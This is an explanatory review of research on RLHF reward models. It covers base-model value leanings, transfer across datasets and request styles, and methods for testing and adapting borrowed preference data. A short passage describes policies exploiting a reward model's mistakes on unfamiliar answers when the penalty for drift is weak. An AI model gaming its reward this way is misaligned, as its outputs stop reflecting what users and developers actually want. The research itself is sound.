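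In practice, the formula gives too much importance to very unlikely tokens. If Llama gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a billion and Gemma gives it one in a trillion, the log ratio is 6.9. A word with a probability of 60% in Llama and 1% in Gemma gets only 4.1. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. The word now scores 1.25 and the symbol almost nothing. To validate this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When the test prompts had the same format as the training prompts, all ten words came out on top.

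Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. So the difference between the base models isn't limited to small models, though this comparison used only one question.

The study doesn't explain how the leaning gets into a reward model's scores. The layer that outputs the score is new, so the base model's word probabilities don't feed into it directly.

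### Training two base models on the same comparisons

Public reward models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and used identical settings for both. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork's public set, and four other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, a separate collection.

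With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed early in training. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. About a third of the way through training, the ranks stabilised, but a gap remained.

More data reduced the gap, but the source of the data made little difference. Mitigating the gap took an estimated 100,000 comparisons or more. Some early preference projects collected fewer than that, so a developer who reuses one dataset could easily have too few.

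A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the other two did not close even after 106,000 comparisons. There was also a striking gap between a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had used a regulariser, an extra training term that preserves the model's ability to write text and may also preserve the base model's leanings. These two appear to be the same models that put "love" and "freedom" first in the 2025 study, so the best-known example may overstate how much of the base model's values remains after ordinary training.

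The figure of 100,000 is a rough guide because the researchers tested only two base models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, and tracked the gap with a single question. They also trained small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights, and full training might remove more of the base model's leaning. But they measured only agency and communion, and correcting many leanings at once could take more data.

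### What the comparisons are about

The number of comparisons needed probably also depends on their content. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes the Skywork set as comparisons chosen to target abilities such as mathematics and coding. A choice between two solutions to an algebra problem gives a reward model no information about whether freedom matters more than love. Bhatia and colleagues found a similar problem in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, where the chosen and rejected answers usually take nearly the same stance and differ mostly in style. They think this is the main reason training on such data rarely changes a model's values.

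Far fewer comparisons can have a large effect if they are more targeted. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed a leading reward model's preferences in seven other domains. The result isn't directly comparable with the gap between "love" and "freedom", because a reward model already distinguishes harmful answers from sound ones, and training may only need to reverse which it prefers. Still, it shows that a base model's leanings can survive 77,000 general comparisons without being especially hard to change.

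### Does the base model also matter for policies?

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues studied the same question in policies at about the same time, in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025). Their training runs covered all eight combinations of model (Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B), preference dataset (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and training method (DPO or proximal policy optimisation, PPO).

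They tested each policy with stories in which someone has to comment on a friend's cake, poem or presentation. The story gives the speaker's honest opinion in stars, and the model picks one of eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed to describe polite speech in people:

P(remark) ∝ exp(α × (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × presentation)).

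Information measures how well the remark lets the listener work out the speaker's real opinion, and kindness measures how good it makes the listener feel. Presentation measures how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights w show how much each goal matters, and α shows how consistently the model picks the best remark.

Qwen's weight on information was higher than Llama's with both datasets and both training methods. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information in both models, and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on kindness. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the two models' overall profiles didn't converge.

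The one exception was PPO, after which all four combinations of model and dataset projected a similar balance of honesty and kindness. After DPO, the two models differed. Murthy and colleagues used the same ready-made reward model, ArmoRM, in every PPO run, which may have made the policies more alike. The test also covers only one kind of social situation and a fixed list of remarks.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The study measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when a treatment's "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate". The patterns of bias depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data. However, the models were trained on example answers, not on comparisons between answers.

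DPO tends by design to preserve the starting model's leaning. If annotators split evenly between two answers, the best-fitting scores are equal, so the ideal policy keeps the starting model's odds. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B to side with Democrats on survey questions at different rates, from almost never to almost always. DPO on a balanced mixture of Democratic and Republican answers left the copies close to where they started. Bringing the most extreme ones back to the middle required data with a clear majority of opposing answers. DPO's formula also predicts this. With starting odds of 99 to 1 and β = 0.1, about 61% of the choices would have to favour the less likely answer to make the odds even.

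Supervised fine-tuning, in contrast, brought all eleven copies back to the middle with a roughly even mixture. Liu and colleagues had created these leanings with earlier fine-tuning, so leanings from pretraining may respond differently. They also found, across Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, that how far a policy exaggerated the majority view in its data depended more on the training methods than on the model. Those training data covered the test questions directly, though, and the base model probably matters most on subjects that the preference comparisons don't cover.

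### Whose values does the result express?

Suppose a firm trains a Gemma-based reward model on comparisons from Brazil and finds that it favours advice to stay close to family. The firm can't conclude that this reflects Brazilian preferences, because the same base model trained on American comparisons might favour that advice too. If the firm trained both versions and only the Brazilian one favoured it, the difference would have to come from the data or from chance variation between training runs.

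When reward models with different bases share a bias, that is weaker evidence that it came from the annotators. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three that Skywork had trained with the same procedure on Llama and Qwen bases. All five scored confident wrong answers above wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. They may have learned this from annotators, since the HH-RLHF annotators disliked uncertainty, but their base models may also have learned it from similar web text.

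Some differences between base models may not reflect anybody's values. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models agreed with one another substantially less when their base models had been pretrained from different random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training) than when they shared a pretraining seed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour text from their own base model, even when the researchers separate the models by training data. If the Brazilian firm used its Gemma-based reward model to choose between answers from Gemma and Llama, some of Gemma's wins could come from this bias.

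Training a policy brings in a second base model. If the firm uses its Gemma-based reward model to train a Llama policy, the reward can carry Gemma's leanings while the penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves Llama's. Pairing different bases may also reduce performance. The firm could accurately say that it trained the policy on Brazilian choices, even though an answer about family might reflect Google's or Meta's pretraining more than those choices.

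## Does a reward model carry over to new tasks, products and models?

A reward model carries over only partly. One trained on a single dataset is usually more accurate than chance on another dataset with the same aim, but often clearly less accurate than one trained on the new dataset. It also adjusts poorly when a request calls for an unusual style of answer. Even a reward model that does well on benchmarks can fail to improve a policy, especially if the two started from different models.

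### The same aim, a different dataset

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used six public datasets. The helpfulness datasets were UltraFeedback, the helpful half of HH-RLHF, and HelpSteer3, in which several annotators graded how much better one answer was than another. The harmlessness datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL and the harmless half of HH-RLHF. The researchers trained each reward model on one dataset, then tested it on held-out comparisons from that dataset and on the two others with the same aim.

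The study is mainly about weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the comparisons and a larger model learns from those labels. This imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues also trained reward models on the datasets' own labels, and those results are more relevant to a developer who wants to borrow a dataset. The table shows the accuracy of those built on Llama-3.1-8B.

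| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-RLHF (helpful) | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful) | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The test sets differ in difficulty, so it is fairest to compare scores within a column, where the test set is the same. On HH-RLHF, the HelpSteer3 reward model got 61.0%, against 72.6% for the one trained on HH-RLHF. Guessing would get 50%, so the HelpSteer3 model's gain over guessing was only about half as large. On UltraFeedback, reward models trained on other datasets scored only 4 to 6 points lower than the one trained on UltraFeedback.

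Across all six datasets and two families of models, reward models trained on a different dataset were on average 5.2 points less accurate than those trained on the target dataset. The gap averaged 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, though, a Llama reward model trained on RAIL was more accurate (96.5%) than one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own comparisons (89.3%).

Replacing the original labels with a small model's labels lowered scores by another 1.2 points on average, so the change of dataset caused most of the loss. The losses also appear when a reward model chooses among several answers. Le and colleagues had three of the reward models trained on a small model's labels choose from four answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked the best answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the one trained on HelpSteer3 and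 44.2% for the one trained on HH-RLHF.

Le and colleagues suggest that training shifts a model's internal representations towards features specific to the source dataset. To counter this, they added a penalty for moving the final-layer vectors away from those of the original model. For a Llama model trained on a small model's HelpSteer3 labels, the penalty raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% on HH-RLHF and from 75.7% to 77.6% on HelpSteer3. That fits their explanation, but the penalty reduced the average gap to a reward model trained on the target dataset only from 6.4 to 5.5 points. With the penalty, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on HH-RLHF, worse than the small model that had labelled its data.

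The datasets also differ in several ways at once, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and preferred answers 389, compared with 162 and 56 in the helpful half of HH-RLHF. People labelled both, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Prompt shift, response shift and preference shift may all contribute to the loss, and the experiments can't separate their effects.

### Requests for a different style

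Sometimes the users and the subject stay the same, but a request calls for an unusual kind of answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to such requests. It starts from ordinary prompts, such as a request to define "armed robbery". Language models wrote four answers to each prompt, varying in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. Each set of answers has four new prompts, each making one of the answers the most suitable. For "armed robbery", one new prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases.

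The benchmark contains 1,097 of these sets, covering chat, writing, safety, and reasoning in maths and code. Zhou and Li checked that the maths and code answers were correct, so that a reward model couldn't succeed just by spotting mistakes. Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model with a fixed preference, such as for detailed answers, would pick correctly 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

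The best result among 24 setups was 49.3%, from the general model Qwen3-235B when asked to rank the four answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller dedicated reward model, got 49.2% and had the highest accuracy on pairs, 70.0%. The reward models therefore respond to what the prompt asks for, but the best of them still choose the wrong answer about half the time.

Rewording a request often changed the ranking of the four answers. The Skywork model kept the same order across all three wordings 58% of the time, and Qwen3-235B did so only 16% of the time. Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

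The Skywork model was weakest on reasoning, where it picked the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 56% in chat. Zhou and Li think this is because correct solutions allow less variation in style. Smaller general models acting as judges did worse on writing, where the answers were longest.

Language models wrote all the answers and the tailored prompts, and everything is in English. Real users may express what they want less clearly, which would make the task harder. Zhou and Li also didn't train policies with the reward models, so the effect on finished chatbots is unknown.

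### Preferences the prompt leaves out

Users often don't say what they want, so their preferences are part of the hidden context. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. The reward model had to pick the answer that covered them.

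Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, choosing correctly 72–76% of the time depending on the subject. The best dedicated reward model, InternLM2-7B, got 66–75%. The reward models received no information about the user, and no judge could reliably work out an unusual preference from the question alone, so their mistakes don't show that they can't personalise.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the scores were better than chance because much of what one person wants is what most people want. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. Human annotators rated them 4.3–4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9–5.0 for the chosen answers. Some of the accuracy may therefore reflect ordinary judgements of quality.

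When Ma and colleagues gave the reward models up to ten relevant items from the user's history, accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of what the user probably wanted. With this list, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did better than they had without any history. When Gemini received the history along with the actual list of points the user wanted, it chose correctly 98–99% of the time.

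Gemini had used the same list to write the answers, so a near-perfect score isn't surprising. Still, the results suggest that inferring what a person wants is harder for reward models than applying a clear list. The lower scores on RMGAP are consistent with this, since it is easier to check whether an answer covers four named points than whether its tone suits a workshop for teenagers.

### High benchmark scores, worse policies

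A developer may also keep the task and the users but replace the policy. *RewardBench 2* reports an experiment in which researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT separately with each of 17 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT is an open model trained on example answers but not on preferences. The researchers used PPO with β = 0.05 and prompts from the Tulu preference dataset, then averaged each policy's scores on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1.

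The table shows the reward models trained with the same settings. Some combinations had two runs, so those rows give a range. The best-of-16 column uses a different group of tests, so its figures aren't comparable with the reinforcement learning figures.

| Reward model's starting model | Comparisons used | Benchmark score | Policy after reinforcement learning | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
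| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1–60.0 | 59.5–60.3 | 53.0–53.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 58.5 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 54.5–55.8 | 55.7–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |

With the same comparisons and settings, starting the reward model from Llama instead of Tulu raised its benchmark score by 4 or 5 points and made it better at choosing among 16 answers. But reinforcement learning with the Llama-based reward model improved the policy by less than 2 points, compared with 6.3 for the Tulu-based one. Both starting models came from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differed only in their later training. A reward model can therefore score higher and still improve the policy less, even when it shares a pretrained model with the policy.

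Prompts mattered too. A Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork comparisons scored higher on the benchmark than one trained only on Tulu comparisons, but produced a slightly worse policy. The reinforcement learning prompts came from the Tulu collection, so they matched the Skywork-trained reward model less well.

When both the starting model and the prompts matched, the reward model's benchmark score made little difference to the policy's performance over a wide range. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.7 produced policies scoring between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. The worst scored 6.1 and lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

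This is good evidence that the best reward model on a leaderboard can be the wrong one for a particular policy. How often this happens is less clear, because the experiment covers one starting policy and five mismatched reward models. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't remove the gap.

Ma and colleagues trained a tiny policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with each of six reward models. Its average score for meeting users' wishes started at 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The least accurate reward model raised it to 0.33, while a larger and more accurate one from the same developer lowered it to 0.08. The researchers had set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, which left the policy unusually free to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

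### How a policy reaches unfamiliar answers

The Llama-based reward models chose well among the starting policy's answers, so the trouble may begin when training changes what the policy writes.

Suppose the starting model produces a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts. A dataset of 100,000 of its answers has about a 90% chance of containing none, so the reward model has to extrapolate. If it mistakenly scores this kind of answer 0.69 points above all the others, the ideal policy at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of producing it by exp(0.69/0.05), or about a million, and so produces it about half the time. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model would return such an answer only about once in 60,000 prompts.

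A policy can therefore produce answers unlike any in the dataset, even though it starts from the model that wrote the dataset's answers. More comparisons of the old kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy. Training makes a reward model that is not flexible enough to match people's preferences everywhere fit best on the answers in its dataset. Once the policy writes different answers, a different fit would be better.

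Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) described this mismatch earlier in *It Takes Two*. They built ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality from Llama 2 7B, using Stack Exchange questions and answers, and trained the policies with the reward models in different pairings. Beyond a certain quality, further improvements to either model did not improve the result.

To find out why, they had two of the policies answer 1,000 prompts and asked people which answer in each pair they preferred. The best reward model disagreed with people on 35–40% of the pairs, although it did well on existing answers to the same kind of question. Removing the prompts that caused disagreement improved the policy after reinforcement learning.

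Some of that disagreement would remain with any reward model, because people disagree with one another. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. The two policies' answers may also have been closer in quality than those in the original dataset. The share of mistakes caused by unfamiliar answers is therefore probably well below 35%.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) comes closer to isolating response shift. The researchers trained two reward models using the same prompts, with GPT-4.1 choosing between the answers. One was trained on pairs of answers from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and the other on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. The reward model trained on the policy's own answers produced a better policy. That policy's win rate was 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for the other, and it scored 0.304, compared with 0.280, on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions.

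A public dataset of comparisons between excellent answers may therefore be less useful to a developer than comparisons between the mediocre answers their own model writes. Combining both kinds raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged. The researchers suspect that the added Gemini answers trained the reward model to favor superficial features that GPT-4.1, which also judged the results, rates highly.

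Besides unfamiliar answers, a bad match could come from scores that differ too little. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences. If two answers are equally likely and their scores differ by 0.01 instead of 1, the basic training signal is 100 times weaker. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy within a fixed amount of training if its scores for the policy's answers vary too little. Since each policy produces different answers, the best reward model for one may not be the best for another. Small score differences could also explain why the Llama-based reward models worked for best-of-16 but not for reinforcement learning.

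### A chat reward model in a maths tutor

Suppose a company uses a reward model trained on general chat to build a maths tutor for ten-year-olds. A child writes that 3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12. Answer A gives the correct sum, 7/8, and shows the working. Answer B asks the child how many eighths make three quarters. All three shifts are likely in this case.

| Shift | General chat data | Maths tutor |
|---|---|---|
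| Prompt shift | Mostly complete requests from adults | Half-finished working, misspellings and wrong answers from children |
| Response shift | Full explanations and finished pieces of work | Short hints and questions |
| Preference shift | Annotators choose answer A, which solves the problem | Teachers choose answer B, which lets the child solve it |

More comparisons from general chat users might help the reward model handle incomplete requests, but they would worsen the preference shift by adding votes for A. Even if A's lead is modest, reinforcement learning could then produce a tutor that nearly always gives the answer away.

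Tests of tutoring support this concern. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), annotators had instructions to prefer responses that don't reveal the final answer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model on RewardBench 2, matched only 64% of their choices. *MathTutorBench* (2025) tested whether reward models score expert teachers' replies above novices'. General reward models did only slightly better than chance, while one trained on teaching comparisons was right 84% of the time. These test-set results don't measure how much less children would learn from a badly matched tutor.

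The company could write "don't reveal the answer" in the prompt, which would give the reward model part of the hidden context. Zhou and Li's results suggest this would help but wouldn't be fully reliable.

Another difference is that the quality of a tutor's reply may depend on what happens next. A hint that leaves the child stuck has failed, however well written it is. *PEARL* (2026) therefore describes a reward for whole tutoring conversations. An AI judge checks, among other things, whether the tutor leaks the answer, overloads the student or offers emotional support. Unfinished conversations can't earn a positive reward. General chat comparisons usually cover one reply at a time, so they contain little evidence about any of this.

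Medical assistants raise similar problems. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) argues that general reward models suit medicine badly because they combine accuracy, safety, compliance and empathy in one score, although their importance varies from case to case. In principle, a single score can reflect this variation, because it depends on the prompt as well as the answer. But the reward model has to learn the right balance from its training data, and general chat data may contain few comparisons between a kinder answer and a medically safer one.

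Some developers do not reuse a general reward model at all. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) describes a medical model trained on 10,000 exam questions with checkable answers and 10,000 open-ended tasks. GPT-5 Chat wrote the prompt and marking criteria for each open-ended task from a published case report. This avoids relying on the preferences of general chat annotators, but the model is then trained partly to meet GPT-5 Chat's criteria for a good medical answer. Training did not penalize the model for diverging from the starting model, so mistakes in those criteria could have a large effect on the answers patients receive.

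## How can a developer test and adapt borrowed preference data?

A developer can check whether borrowed data suit new users by collecting a few hundred comparisons from them. If the data don't suit them, several methods can adapt the data, but none can reveal a preference that the new users have never expressed.

### A test on fresh comparisons

Suppose a bank in Nairobi wants to use a public reward model for its customer chatbot. The bank takes 400 real questions, samples two answers to each from the policy it plans to use, and asks customers which they prefer. The reward model picks the same answer as the customer 62% of the time. The test covers all three shifts because the questions and answers are the bank's own.

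Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard margin of error for such a figure. For a share p of n independent comparisons, the 95% interval extends

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

on either side.

| Comparisons | Margin of error | 95% interval around 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10.6 points | 51–73% |
| 400 | 4.8 points | 57–67% |
| 1,600 | 2.4 points | 60–64% |

Suppose two customers who judge the same pair agree 66% of the time. With 400 comparisons, the bank can't tell whether the reward model predicts a customer's choice any worse than another customer would. The 66% is also an estimate, so if it came from a different 400 pairs, the margin on the difference would be 6.6 points. Miller recommends comparing two models on the same questions, because some questions are hard for both. If the bank did the same with its pairs and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.5,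 the margin would fall to 4.7 points, still more than the 4-point gap between the reward model and the customers. With 1,600 shared pairs, the margin would be about 2.4 points, small enough to detect that gap.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Miller found that the standard error could triple after accounting for test questions that shared a passage of text. The median annotator in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* made 67 comparisons. At that rate, the bank's 400 comparisons would come from six people. The bank would learn much more from 200 customers making two choices each.

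Small samples also need a different formula for the margin of error. If the reward model matched all 20 choices from one group, the usual formula would give a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for samples below a few hundred. For 20 matches out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

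Results can differ a lot by subject. *DualEval* (2026) reports a similar check of two reward models against human choices. The public model matched 71% of choices in mathematics but only 57% in coding. The coding result is based on 195 pairs, and the lower end of its uncertainty interval is barely above the rate expected from guessing.

### Human agreement as the yardstick

People disagree about which answer is better, so no reward model can match every choice. Omar, Dror and colleagues explain in *AltRA-Test* (2026) that even a human annotator wouldn't score 100% against the majority's labels, and that the best possible score depends on the task. For example, 62% accuracy might be poor for arithmetic but excellent for poetry.

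A reward model should at least match the rate at which humans agree with each other, but it can exceed that rate. If 78% of customers prefer the same answer in every pair, two random customers agree 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), while a reward model that always picked the majority's answer would match 78% of choices.

The bank also shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as a pass, because a test with 80 comparisons would rarely find one. Omar and colleagues instead require evidence that the model's labels agree closely with people's. Their procedure, designed for language models acting as judges, needs at least three human labels per item. It draws a random sample of items with three labels each, measures how well the labels agree, then replaces one label per item with the model's and measures again. It repeats this many times, and the model passes if the replacement raises disagreement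 by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repeats.

About 100 items are often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of cases, or 47% with the best prompt for each. Since the test uses only the model's choices, the bank could apply it to a reward model too.

How often annotators agree depends on the instructions they receive. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised the share of comparisons on which annotators didn't contradict one another from 63% to 75%. The bank would therefore need to give the same instructions to everyone whose choices it compares.

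### When the average hides a group

An overall figure of 62% could come from 66% for nine tenths of the bank's customers and 26% for the other tenth. The reward model would be as good as a human for most people and much worse than chance for the rest. Even 40 comparisons from the smaller group would expose a failure that large, if the bank recorded which customers belonged to the group. Estimating the group's rate to within 4 points would take about 460 comparisons. The bank may therefore have to collect disproportionately many comparisons from small groups, then weight the results when it calculates an average.

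*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) treats a reward model as fair if it ranks answers with about the same accuracy for every group. That is a reasonable starting point, but some groups disagree more among themselves than others, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models match human ratings less closely where annotators disagree. It is therefore fairer to compare each group's accuracy with the agreement rate inside that group. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass their test overall without matching a smaller group, and suggest running the test separately for each group.

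### DIAL: learning from unlabelled text

If the bank has plenty of customer messages but no comparisons, it could try DIAL, which Wu and Choudhury (2025) describe in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. DIAL uses comparisons from the source, along with unlabelled prompts and answers from the target.

The base model turns each prompt and answer into a vector. A small network called the critic learns to score source vectors higher than target ones, and the gap between its average scores for the two sets estimates the Wasserstein distance between them. Training then adjusts the base model's vectors to shrink that gap, while a separate output learns to score answers from the source comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. As training alternates between these steps, the vectors carry less information about which domain a text came from, so what the reward model learns on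 the source should apply to the target.

Wu and Choudhury tested this with Gemma 2B as the base model. The figures below are average accuracies, except in the last row, which gives the average rank correlation with human scores.

| Source → target | Source comparisons only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites → original Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
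| 10 safety examples → full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Essay fragments → whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In the first test, DIAL did as well as training on target labels. But the Korean, Thai and Chinese texts were machine translations of English Reddit posts, and the original readers' votes served as the correct answers. The test therefore measures whether DIAL can remove the effect of language when preferences stay the same. The essay result shows that DIAL also struggles when the texts differ greatly. A simpler method that added training on the preferred source answers did equally well on the essays.

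Wu and Choudhury also prove a limit on the error:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance and K limits how quickly scores can change as the text changes. The proof assumes that one true reward applies in both domains. If Brazilian readers want a condolence message to mention faith and the American annotators didn't, DIAL can help a reward model recognise the Portuguese message as equivalent to the English one. It would then give the message the score that Americans would have given it. Removing the differences between domains may even erase the information a reward model would need to treat the two groups differently.

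The vectors can also line up in the wrong way. Wu and Choudhury give the example of picking the odd one out. The right answer is a vegetable among fruits in the source, but a fruit among vegetables in the target. Training could match the vectors for fruit and vegetables but teach the reward model only to avoid fruit, which would lead it to favor the wrong answer in the target.

DIAL seems best suited to prompt shift and response shift. In another experiment, Wu and Choudhury treated a policy's newest answers as the target and updated the reward model after each round of reinforcement learning. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model, which suggests that DIAL can help when training leads a policy towards unfamiliar answers.

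### Reward models for individual countries

When a developer has some comparisons from the target group, the simplest method is to continue training the borrowed reward model on them. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to improve on this with PRISM data from seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

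Their method uses a general reward model to decide which comparisons matter. First it discards comparisons where the general model already agrees with the country's annotator, leaving a third to a half of the data. It then gives each remaining comparison the weight

min(1, exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / T)),

where r is the general model's score and T is a setting close to 1. If the general model puts the rejected answer 0.5 points ahead, the comparison gets a weight of about 0.61. With a lead of 3 points, the weight is only 0.05.

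Oh and colleagues applied the method to two general reward models, an older one from OpenAssistant and the newer Tülu 3. The table shows average accuracy on held-out comparisons from the seven countries.

| Further training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Disagreements only, unweighted | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| All comparisons, weighted | 61.1% | 63.0% |
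| Disagreements only, weighted | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Disagreements only, weighted and tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

Training only on disagreements did worse than guessing, which isn't surprising, because every example taught the reward model to reverse its earlier judgement. Adding the weights fixed this. But on average, the full method beat ordinary training by only about one point for the older model and did worse than ordinary training for the newer one, so the gain of nearly 7 points for Mexico is not typical.

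The averages are also less certain than one might expect from the number of comparisons. Countries with just over 20 respondents qualified, and Oh and colleagues held out 15% of each country's users for testing, so some test sets may represent only three or four people.

Oh and colleagues give less weight to an annotator's choice that strongly conflicts with the general model, on the debatable assumption that it is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. This should limit the damage from careless annotators, but it also suppresses the clearest differences between groups. If the general model scored condolence messages without religion much higher than religious ones, the method would nearly ignore a Chilean annotator's choice of a message that mentioned God.

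On survey questions, the method raised the average similarity between reward scores and national opinion from 83% to 90%. That average covers only four countries, chosen because the method had done best there on PRISM, and Australia's figure fell slightly. Like Elle's measure, this one also depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores.

### MixDPO: some choices are firmer than others

Standard DPO assumes that every annotator responds equally sharply to a difference in quality. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace the fixed β with a range of values, using a model that economists developed to study choices such as how to travel to work. With Δ for the difference between the two answers' log probability ratios, the loss becomes

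−log(average over β of σ(β × Δ)).

Training learns the range of β along with the policy, and needs no information about who the annotators are.

Suppose the policy strongly favours the answer that an annotator rejected, so that Δ = −40. With β fixed at 0.1, DPO gives the annotator's recorded choice a probability of 1.8%. If β is 0.02 for half of choices and 0.18 for the other half, its average is still 0.1, but the probability rises to about 16%. The loss falls from 4.0 to 1.9, so a surprising choice affects the policy less.

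Imai and colleagues tried two distributions for β, lognormal and gamma. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of a model that had learned only from example answers. The table gives the trained models' win rates.

| Dataset | Policy | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
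| Community Alignment | Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

Pythia's gains on PRISM are large, but on Community Alignment all three versions did worse than the model without preference training. The gamma version also lost 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF. The lognormal version is the safer choice, but with 425 test prompts, most of its gains are within the margin of error.

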